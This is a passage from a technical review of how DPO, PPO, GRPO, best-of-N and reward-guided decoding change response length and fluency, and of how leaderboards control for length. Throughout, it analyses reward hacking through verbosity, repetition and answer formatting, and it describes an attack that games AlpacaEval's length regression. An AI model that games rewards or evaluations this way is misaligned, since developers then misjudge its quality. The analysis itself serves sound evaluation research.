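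The paraphrase term helped the reward model handle kinds of changes it had not seen in training. It somewhat reduced accuracy on the original text for every type of prompt, and on safety prompts the ordinary model did better even on altered text. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses or to select training examples. A language-model judge preferred the results from the model trained with the paraphrase term in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge still preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons when the two answers differed by no more than three tokens, so the advantage did not come from length.

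Accuracy shows that scores move, but only the raw scores show whether damaged text scores higher or lower. The clearest example comes from RewardBench's maths problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scores of correct solutions fell sharply and those of incorrect ones rose. One reward model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. A policy trained on such scores could earn reward by putting a wrong answer in a LaTeX box.

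A direct test of fluency would score the same response before and after adding errors to it, and report the average change with its sign. It should also report the spread, because a reward model that scores damaged text 2 points lower on average may still score it higher in some cases, and optimisation will favour those cases.

### Repetition in steered models

Steering a language model toward a topic can also produce less fluent text that scores higher, even without a reward model. Macocco and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning, with the goal of raising a 0 to 2 rating of how well a text incorporated a concept such as carrots. They told the language-model judge to ignore grammar and coherence when giving this rating, so it was designed to largely exclude fluency.

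When steering succeeded in base models, concept ratings rose and fluency fell, largely because the models repeated the target word. Macocco and colleagues also used an automatic score to measure each text's similarity to the concept, and it had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept ratings. The text that mostly repeated that carrots are carrots had a similarity of 0.60, while the well-formed description of carrots had 0.54. The repetitive text also had lower perplexity, so both measures would rank it above the description.

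Prompting and fine-tuning raised the concept rating more than steering did and kept the text more fluent, so the trade-off was not inevitable. In instruction-tuned models, steering barely reduced fluency or raised the concept rating. Steering beat both alternatives when the aim was to remove toxic language instead of adding a topic. The parallel with reward models is incomplete because steering does not search for text with a high score, but the results show how easily repetition can satisfy a measure that checks only whether something is present.

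### Three cases behind a higher reward

When reward rises and the writing has changed, there are three possibilities to tell apart, and perplexity alone cannot do it.

| Case | Perplexity | Fluency as people judge it | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency lost | Higher | Lower | Misspellings, fragments, stray symbols |
| Unusual style | Higher | Unchanged | Rare words, dense or ornate sentences |
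| Fluency lost, but hidden | Unchanged or lower | Lower | Repetition, stock phrases in a loop |

In the first case, the reward model overrates garbled text, and a stronger KL penalty may help because such text is improbable. In the second, there may be nothing to fix, and a stronger penalty would only push the policy back toward plainer wording. In the third, the penalty offers little protection, and measuring repetition directly would work better.

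In the invented comparison from the first section, method C could illustrate either of the first two cases, and method B the third. People could check this by rating the fluency of equal-length excerpts without knowing which method produced them. The sample should include random responses as well as each method's highest-scoring ones, where a reward model's worst errors are concentrated.

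## How do alignment methods differ in their effect on length and fluency?

Length enters each alignment method's formula in a different place, so two methods trained on the same preferences can change length differently. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest case, because a model that imitates example answers tends to copy their length. With the other methods, the effect depends on whether the formula sums or averages over tokens, and on what the reward model prefers.

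### DPO adds up small changes

DPO has no separate reward model, but solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives every response an implicit one. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, it is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, small changes add up over a long response. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and the policy gives each token a log-probability that is on average 0.05 nats higher than under the reference model, the implicit reward is 2.0 for a 400-token response and 0.5 for a 100-token one. To reach 2.0 with 100 tokens, the policy would have to raise the log-probability by an average of 0.2 nats per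 token.

Summing over tokens doesn't by itself favour long text. If the rejected response is the longer one, small decreases per token can greatly lower its reward. The direction of the effect on length therefore depends on which responses are longer in the preference data and on how the policy generalises from them.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can greatly amplify a small length difference in its training data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of about 8%. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO, and its answers were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data. The answers were longest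 when $\beta$ was small, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

As a remedy, they subtracted $\alpha$ points per token from the reward in the original objective and derived DPO again. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\alpha\,(T_w-T_l)\big),$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The plus sign may look odd for a length penalty. It gives a longer preferred response a head start, so the policy has less left to learn from that pair. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and the two implicit rewards are still equal. The pair's weight in training is proportional to 0.5 if the responses are equally long, 0.27 if the preferred one is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

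With this term, answers stayed much closer in length to the supervised model's. GPT-4 compared them with the preferred answers in the data, and their win rate rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

The penalty also allowed a smaller $\beta$ without long answers. Some penalised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were close to 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. These models had also moved further from the reference model. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length, so the extra length is not simply a by-product of divergence.

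### Discounting or averaging the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation of DPO's wordiness. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the derivative is larger for less probable responses, which are usually the longer ones. This argument is weaker than it looks because training adjusts the model's parameters, and the difference cancels when the derivative is carried through to them. The derivatives with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size. Length still has an effect because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more tokens through which to change the parameters.

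DPO may make models wordier rather than briefer because penalizing a long response doesn't necessarily favor short ones. When the preferred response is longer, DPO directly makes a long text more likely. When the rejected response is longer, DPO makes that text less likely, but the probability it loses may go to other long texts.

Their method, LD-DPO, discounts the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If the shorter response has $m$ tokens, the log-probability of the longer one becomes

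$$\sum_{t\le m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+c\sum_{t>m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad 0\le c\le 1.$$

Setting $c=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $c=0$ ignores the surplus. Suppose the 400-token response from the example above is paired with the 100-token one, and the same discount applies to the reference model. At $c=0.5$, the longer response's implicit reward falls from 2.0 to 1.25.

Liu, Bai and colleagues tested LD-DPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They report that responses were 10% to 40% shorter than with DPO and that benchmark scores improved. More capable models were less sensitive to length in the first place. A drawback is that the discount depends only on a token's position, so a mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer counts for less than the same mistake near the start, even if the last paragraph contains the conclusion.

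SimPO, a method that Meng and others introduced in 2024, drops the reference model and replaces the sum with an average per token:

$$\hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\pi(y\mid x)=-\beta\log\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y\mid x).$$

The second form shows that SimPO trains the policy to assign lower perplexity to preferred responses than to rejected ones. Length no longer multiplies the reward but still affects it, because the opening tokens of a text are the hardest to predict and weigh more in a short average. The earlier invented texts have an average negative log-probability of $1.5+12.5/T$ nats per token. With $\beta=2$, before any training, a 20-token response has a reward of −4.25 and an equally fluent 200-token one has −3.13. If the short response is preferred, its reward starts lower than the rejected one's, so the pair gets extra weight in training, which should push towards brevity,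 if anything.

Liu, Bai and colleagues write that earlier corrections, including SimPO, either didn't shorten responses much or reduced their quality somewhat. But they were presenting a competing method, so an independent comparison of lengths would be more convincing.

### PPO charges for divergence, token by token

In PPO, a reward model scores the whole response, and the KL penalty is a sum over its tokens. The policy therefore receives

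$$r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

On average, each further token can only add to the KL divergence, so the penalty tends to grow with length. How fast it grows depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If the log-ratio averages 0.1 nats per token and $\beta=0.05$, 100 extra tokens reduce the reward by half a point. If the reward model adds only 0.3 points for those tokens, the longer answer gets a lower net reward.

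But as with repetition, the penalty is low for predictable padding, such as a stock closing paragraph. This fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that PPO lengthened answers with all three of their helpfulness reward models.

### GRPO and long wrong answers

GRPO has a length effect of its own, which can appear even when the reward ignores length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to one division in the formula. For a group of $G$ responses, and leaving out the clipping rule, each update follows

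$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$ and $T_i$ its length. Every token in a response has the weight $A_i/T_i$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. In a 100-token answer, training pushes each token down with a weight of 0.01. In a 1,000-token answer the weight is 0.001, so long wrong answers get off lightly. Among correct answers the effect is reversed, and the tokens of short ones get the strongest push upwards.

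Correct answers should therefore become shorter and wrong ones longer. The effect on mean length depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, so mean length should rise on hard problems, where most attempts fail. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, wrote longer reasoning as training went on. Some of this growth may have come from the division, though many researchers took it as a sign of emerging skills such as self-correction.

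The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of $T_i$. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. Without that step, a small explicit length penalty would also stay small, even when responses differ only in length.

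Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward's rise had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers while maintaining reasoning performance. The comparison changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, although shorter wrong answers are what we would expect if that division had encouraged long ones.

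*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether the division by length affects accuracy by comparing training only on correct responses with training only on wrong ones. The division should push the two runs in opposite directions, but the performance trends were the same with the corrected formula, which omits it, as with the standard one. Removing the division therefore appears to affect length more than accuracy.

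Some PPO implementations have the same problem as GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all five divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula contains no such division. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where programmers pack text into fixed-length blocks and the division is harmless. Two papers that report using PPO may therefore have used different objectives, and readers can only tell which by checking the code.

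### The same training with a verifier and with a reward model

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reward from that of the training prompts. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model with PPO several times, using 5,000 prompts per run. Some runs used a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known correct one. Others used a Skywork reward model, which scores the whole response. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields, open-ended chat requests, or a mixture.

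They used no KL penalty and gave every token in a batch equal weight instead of dividing each response's loss by its length. Differences between the runs should therefore come mostly from the rewards and the prompts. The table gives response lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more demanding prompts.

| Reward | Training prompts | AlpacaEval, median | Arena-Hard, median | Arena-Hard, mean | Arena-Hard, cut off at the limit |
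|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 668 | 613 | 1,444 | 25.6% |
| Verifier | Maths or academic | 434 to 440 | 734 to 740 | 819 to 861 | 2.2% to 3.2% |
| Reward model | Maths | 400 | 698 | 759 | 1.4% |
| Reward model | Academic | 528 | – | – | – |
| Reward model | Half maths, half chat | 665 | 892 | 1,005 | 1.8% |
| Reward model | Chat | 729 | 970 | 1,062 | 1.4% |

On AlpacaEval, policies trained with the same reward model had median lengths from 400 to 729 tokens, depending only on the training prompts. With maths prompts, training with the reward model led to shorter answers than training with the verifier. A developer therefore can't predict the change in length from the reward model alone, because the prompts determine which of its preferences the policy can learn. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, every trained model stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base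 model's 466, so the changes in conversational answers did not carry over to maths.

In the Arena-Hard columns, every trained model with reported lengths has a lower mean length than the base model but a higher median. The mean fell because fewer responses hit the 4,096-token limit (last column). A quarter of the base model's responses hit it, and they account for about 1,050 of the 1,444 tokens in its mean. The others averaged about 530 tokens. After training on chat prompts, only 1.4% of responses hit the limit, and the others averaged about 1,020 tokens. Training thus nearly doubled the average length of responses that ended on their own, while the overall mean fell by a quarter.

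The verifier's median responses became a third shorter on AlpacaEval but a fifth longer on Arena-Hard. Such changes are hard to interpret, partly because a base model with no instruction training often fails to stop, so a comparison with it mixes learning to finish with learning to write more or less. Most configurations were also trained only once, so small differences, such as that between 400 and 434 tokens, may be noise.

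### Best-of-N stays close to the model but keeps the reward model's taste

Best-of-N changes no parameters, which limits how far it can move. To see how far, suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than $y$. Choosing the best of $N$ samples multiplies the probability of $y$ by about $Nu^{N-1}$. The average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses is the KL divergence, and it comes to

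$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula is an upper bound because real samples sometimes coincide, and selection then changes the distribution less. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) recount in *TreeBoN* that early estimates covered small values of $N$, and that Beirami and others later extended them to all values. The bound is 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It doesn't depend on the reward model or the length of the response, whereas PPO's divergence can grow with every token.

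Unlike PPO, best-of-N limits how much fluency can suffer. It can only choose from the $N$ responses it samples, so it makes any response at most $N$ times as likely as before. If one in a million of the model's responses is garbled, at most 64 in a million are garbled after best-of-64, however much the reward model overrates them.

Length has no similar protection, because long and short responses are both common among ordinary samples. If length and reward are roughly normally distributed among the responses to a prompt, the chosen response is longer than average by about

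$$\rho\,s_T\,m_N,$$

where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation, $s_T$ is the standard deviation of length and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. In an invented case with $s_T=60$ tokens and $N=16$, $m_N$ is 1.77. A correlation of 0.5 makes the chosen responses 53 tokens longer, and one of −0.3 makes them 32 tokens shorter. Quadrupling the number of samples to 64 raises the first figure only to about 70. Best-of-N therefore inherits the direction of the reward model's preference, but the natural spread of lengths limits the size of the effect.

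In the PiKa experiment, the reward model picked the longest of five responses more often than chance. This was in effect a test of best-of-5, and it suggests that the method moderately increases response length. Plotting mean length against $N$ for several reward models would measure the effect directly and take little compute.

### Reward-guided decoding and its missing lengths

Reward-guided decoding also leaves the parameters alone, but it selects many times within one response, so the limit of $N$ does not apply to the response as a whole. In Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the selection happens at every token. The method takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

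$$\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\cdot r(x,y_{<t},v),$$

where the first term is the language model's own score for token $v$ and $w$ sets the influence of the reward model. Length has no term of its own. It depends on whether an ending outscores one more token.

Khanov and colleagues report reward, diversity and coherence. Diversity is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in a response that are distinct. Coherence is the similarity between the vectors that a sentence-embedding model produces for the prompt and the response. The first two rows below use a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data, and the last three use a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and data from Reddit. Rewards are comparable only within each group.

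| Model | Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Greedy decoding | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Llama | ARGS | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| OPT | DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |
| OPT | PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| OPT | ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |

"ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search" reports a 19.56% improvement in average reward, but a percentage has no meaning for a score whose zero is arbitrary. The same reward model also guided the decoding and graded the result. GPT-4, a partly independent judge, rated ARGS at least as high as greedy decoding in 64.33% of comparisons.

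DPO's diversity score of 0.096 is very low. If the three shares were equal, only about 46% of the sequences would be distinct, compared with 69% for ARGS. The low score may reflect a real tendency to repeat or just longer responses, since long responses repeat more sequences than short ones and DPO tends to lengthen responses. The comparison doesn't report lengths, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also covers only one small model with one set of training settings.

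The published examples suggest that ARGS changed response length. For a prompt about winter gloves, greedy decoding produced only a clarifying question, while ARGS produced a recommendation for leather gloves followed by seven consecutive sentences beginning with "They are also". The ARGS response is more helpful, but also longer and more repetitive. Because the examples are hand-picked, they can't establish the average effect.

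AdaSearch, the method of Quamar and colleagues, selects blocks of tokens instead of single ones. For most tasks it builds a response from four blocks of 32 tokens, sampling several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest score. The "decay" schedule samples 64 candidates for the first block and only 8 for the last, on the theory that the opening matters most, while the "uniform" schedule samples 30 each time. These are the results for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harmful questions:

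| Method | Reward | Diversity | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.18 | 0.74 | 37.83 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-30 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 34.80 | 0.41 |
| AdaSearch, uniform | 0.20 | 0.70 | 10.55 | 0.30 |
| AdaSearch, decay | 0.23 | 0.70 | 10.65 | 0.32 |

Two of these columns, diversity and coherence, have the same names as columns in the ARGS table but measure different things. Diversity here is the share of distinct word pairs in the whole set of responses. Coherence is the similarity between neighbouring sentences, so a response that just repeated one sentence would get the maximum score of 1.

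Quamar and colleagues interpret the drop in perplexity as better fluency, but their table gives reason to doubt this. The uniform schedule scored lower than best-of-30 on reward, yet its perplexity was less than a third as high, so the drop seems to come from building text in blocks rather than from better alignment. Diversity and coherence also fell. Longer answers could be one cause of the lower perplexity. The formula leaves out the prompt, which inflates the values of short answers most, so perplexity would fall if AdaSearch filled its four blocks where ordinary sampling often stopped early. More repetitive text would also lower perplexity. The differences were much smaller on the other two tasks, positive film reviews and school mathematics. For reviews, perplexity was 12.13 with best-of-30 and 12.03 with the decay schedule.

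The win rates for mathematics have a more direct problem with length, because the researchers told the GPT-4.1 judge that, between two correct answers, a longer and more detailed one "is strongly preferred over a more concise one". The decay schedule's win rate of 77% for Mistral-7B, compared with 54% for best-of-30, may therefore partly reflect this preference for length.

### Token caps and unfinished text

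Token caps make all these comparisons harder to interpret. ARGS stops at 128 tokens on the dialogue data, as does AdaSearch on most tasks. If one policy's answers would all be about 150 tokens long without the cap and another's about 400, both have a mean length of 128 with it. The cap also affects the reward, because a wordy policy's answers break off mid-sentence, while a concise policy's are complete, like the responses in the reward model's training data. Reporting the share of responses that reach the cap would reveal both problems.

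During decoding, the reward model almost always scores partial responses. Qiu and colleagues found that the score of a partial response need not be positively correlated with the score of the finished one. For responses longer than 128 tokens, the score of the first third had little correlation with the final score, even when the partial response ended at a natural break. They therefore guide their search with the implicit reward of a DPO model, which is available for each token.

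Two other groups reached a more favourable view. Quamar and colleagues found that the score after the first block had a correlation of 0.51 with the final score, rising to 0.97 after the third. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) end each segment where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, which often marks the start of a new idea. Scores for these segments correlated much more strongly with the final score than scores for fixed-length segments.

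The results conflict less than they seem to. After three of the four blocks, the partial response already contains at least three quarters of the final text, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. The first block is a harder test, and AdaSearch's decay schedule makes most of its choices there, but the correlation is only 0.51. If that figure pools responses to different prompts, it may also overstate how well the scores rank candidates for the same prompt, and the search uses only that ranking.

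Li and colleagues also observed that longer partial responses score higher on average. A search that compares fragments of different lengths would therefore tend to favour the longer ones. Their method accepts a segment with a probability that depends on how its score compares with a threshold, which rises as the response grows. Methods that compare blocks of equal size mostly avoid the problem, but still face it when one candidate ends before another.

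### Direction of change by method

The table gives the direction of each effect as far as these studies measured it. "No result" marks a gap in the evidence.

| Method | How length enters | Change in length | Change in fluency or its proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Through the example answers | No result | No result |
| DPO | Sum of log-ratios over tokens | Longer, about twice the length of the training data | Low diversity in one small model, not adjusted for length |
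| DPO with a length penalty | Head start for longer preferred responses | Much shorter than DPO, slightly longer than the supervised model | No result |
| LD-DPO | Discount on surplus tokens | 10% to 40% shorter than DPO | No result |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | No result | No result |
| PPO with a reward model | The reward model's preference, and a KL penalty summed over tokens | Longer with three helpfulness models; 40% shorter to 9% longer on AlpacaEval, depending on the prompts | Higher diversity than DPO in one small model, not adjusted for length |
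| PPO with a verifier | No direct route without a KL penalty | Median a third shorter on AlpacaEval, a fifth longer on Arena-Hard | Far fewer responses that fail to stop |
| GRPO | Division by response length | Longer, above all for wrong answers | No result |
| Best-of-N | The reward model's preference within each prompt | Probably somewhat longer, from one indirect test | Slightly to moderately lower perplexity in one model |
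| Reward-guided decoding | Scores of unfinished text, and the token cap | No result | Lower perplexity in one model; mixed diversity and coherence |

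## How much of a gain remains when length is held fixed?

The share of a gain that remains ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the reward model, the training prompts and how researchers hold length fixed. Some compare only outputs of similar length. Others estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it, or compare policies that happen to write equally long answers.

### Comparing outputs in the same length range

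Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with the PPO-trained policy inside each bucket. If bucket $k$ holds $n_k$ outputs from the two models together, the non-length reward gain is

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,\big(\bar r_k^{\,\mathrm{PPO}}-\bar r_k^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_k n_k},$$

where $\bar r_k$ is a model's mean reward in that bucket. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that does not come from a shift towards longer outputs. An invented case with two buckets:

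| | Mean reward, short answers | Mean reward, long answers | Share of long answers | Overall mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| After training | 0.1 | 1.1 | 80% | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70, but the gain within each length bucket is only 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from a larger share of long answers, which scored one point higher than short ones even before training.

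These are the results for the three helpfulness reward models:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the share of the gain that remains at fixed length is largest on Stack because answers there were already close to the length limit before training, which left PPO little room to lengthen them. Technical questions may also depend more on content.

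The method works poorly when the two models' lengths barely overlap, as on WebGPT and Stack. A difference can't be measured in a bucket that contains only trained outputs, and the estimate is noisy in one with few untrained outputs. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, and the ratios of non-length gain to total gain were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. On WebGPT the stronger penalty kept answers to about 120 tokens, which improved the overlap a lot, but the total gain shrank to 0.20 and the non-length part was still only 0.03. On Stack the average length fell by only seven tokens, so the second estimate is hardly more reliable than the first.

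Each length bucket also mixes responses to different prompts. An untrained model that averages 100 tokens probably writes 230 only when a question needs a long answer, while the trained policy writes that much for ordinary questions. Since the level of a reward model's scores varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, part of the difference within a bucket may come from the questions.

The ratio also depends on how the length buckets are weighted. Suppose that in the invented case training had added nothing to short answers and 0.2 to long ones. The total gain would be 0.76. The formula gives a non-length gain of 0.10, or 13% of the total. Weighting the buckets by the trained policy's outputs alone gives 0.16 (21%), and weighting them by the untrained model's gives 0.04 (5%).

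### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content. For an output of $T$ tokens and a target length $L$, the reward was

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{T}{L}-1\right|,$$

which peaks at the target and falls in a straight line on either side. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. As a further baseline, the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with mean lengths in tokens in brackets.

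| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, it scored within two points of the learned reward with about half as many tokens.

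Training on length must have changed more than the length of the outputs, because the last row shows that the judges did not simply prefer longer text. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained policy's output, yet it did no better than an ordinary sample, within the margin of error.

Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or pathological text would move the policy far from its starting point and incur a larger penalty, so training may have favored reaching the target with more descriptive answers. The third row fits this explanation, since removing the penalty produced longer answers and lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD. Selection could also have hurt the longest-of-eight baseline, because an unusually long sample may be one in which the model rambled. Nobody compared the content of the answers closely enough to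 decide between these explanations.

### Estimating the effect of length and removing it

Stratification discards information when few outputs fall in the same bucket. Regression uses all of them, at the price of assuming a shape for the effect of length. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to that of the baseline $b$ as

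$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{T_m-T_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ represents general quality. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the function $\tanh$ levels off towards 1 or −1, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

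$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

For example, suppose the fitted model predicts a 60% chance that an answer beats the baseline's when it is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_m=0.8$, the length term contributes $0.8\times\tanh(1)$, or 0.61, to the total log-odds of 0.41. Removing that term leaves log-odds of −0.20, or a 45% chance of winning.

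The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Dividing a win rate by length would generally break both properties.

Controlling for length changed the rankings considerably. The win rate of a GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model moved up 20 places. An open Mistral model tuned with DPO and best-of-16, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this is only weak evidence of an improvement because a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07.

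Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one on instructions where it wrote less. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. "Gameability" in the table is the relative spread of a model's win rate when the researchers prompt it to be concise, to answer normally or to be verbose. The last column concerns an attack described below.

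| Metric | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The fall in gameability overstates how much the effect of the prompts shrank, because gameability is measured relative to each model's average win rate. For the baseline GPT-4 model, the range across the three prompts narrowed from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral from 11 points to less than one. But for GPT-3.5 it widened slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2, and for the small Alpaca model from 0.9 to 2.3. The win rates of these two models rose when length was controlled, so the same relative change covers more points.

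*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar weakness with a Llama model trained to obey length instructions. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of that change may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful, but a developer could still search for the length that scores best.

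The attack in the table exploits the regression. A developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves the good ones at about the baseline's length. The short answers always lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to quality first, and the win rate fell to 12.2%.

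When a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ term is close to 1 on every instruction, and the data cannot separate a length bonus from better quality. The penalty then tends to attribute the shared effect to quality, so the model keeps most of its length bonus. With no responses of similar length to compare, the regression can estimate the gain at equal length only by extrapolating.

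Dubois and colleagues suggest using their approach in alignment training as well, and a simple version works for reward scores. When methods A and B answer the same prompts, researchers can fit

$$r(x_i,y_i^B)-r(x_i,y_i^A)=a+\lambda\,(T_i^B-T_i^A)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $a$ is the estimated gain at equal length and $\varepsilon_i$ the remaining error. Constants specific to a prompt cancel, as they do in a difference of means. Take methods A and B from the invented comparison in the first section, where B scored 0.6 higher with 130 more tokens. Suppose B's answers are 60 tokens longer and score 0.3 higher on half the prompts, and are 200 tokens longer and score 0.9 higher on the rest. The fitted slope is 0.43 points per 100 tokens, and $a$ is only 0.04.

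This estimate also relies on extrapolation, because B is never as short as A. The prompts with the largest length differences may also be the ones on which B added the most substance. Sampling several responses per prompt from each method would give more variation in length on the same question, and so a better estimate of $\lambda$.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Arena applies the same idea to votes by people. Its usual ranking gives each model a Bradley-Terry score based on which of two anonymous answers users prefer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the formula:

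$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_j\gamma_j z_j\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}}=\frac{T_A-T_B}{T_A+T_B}.$$

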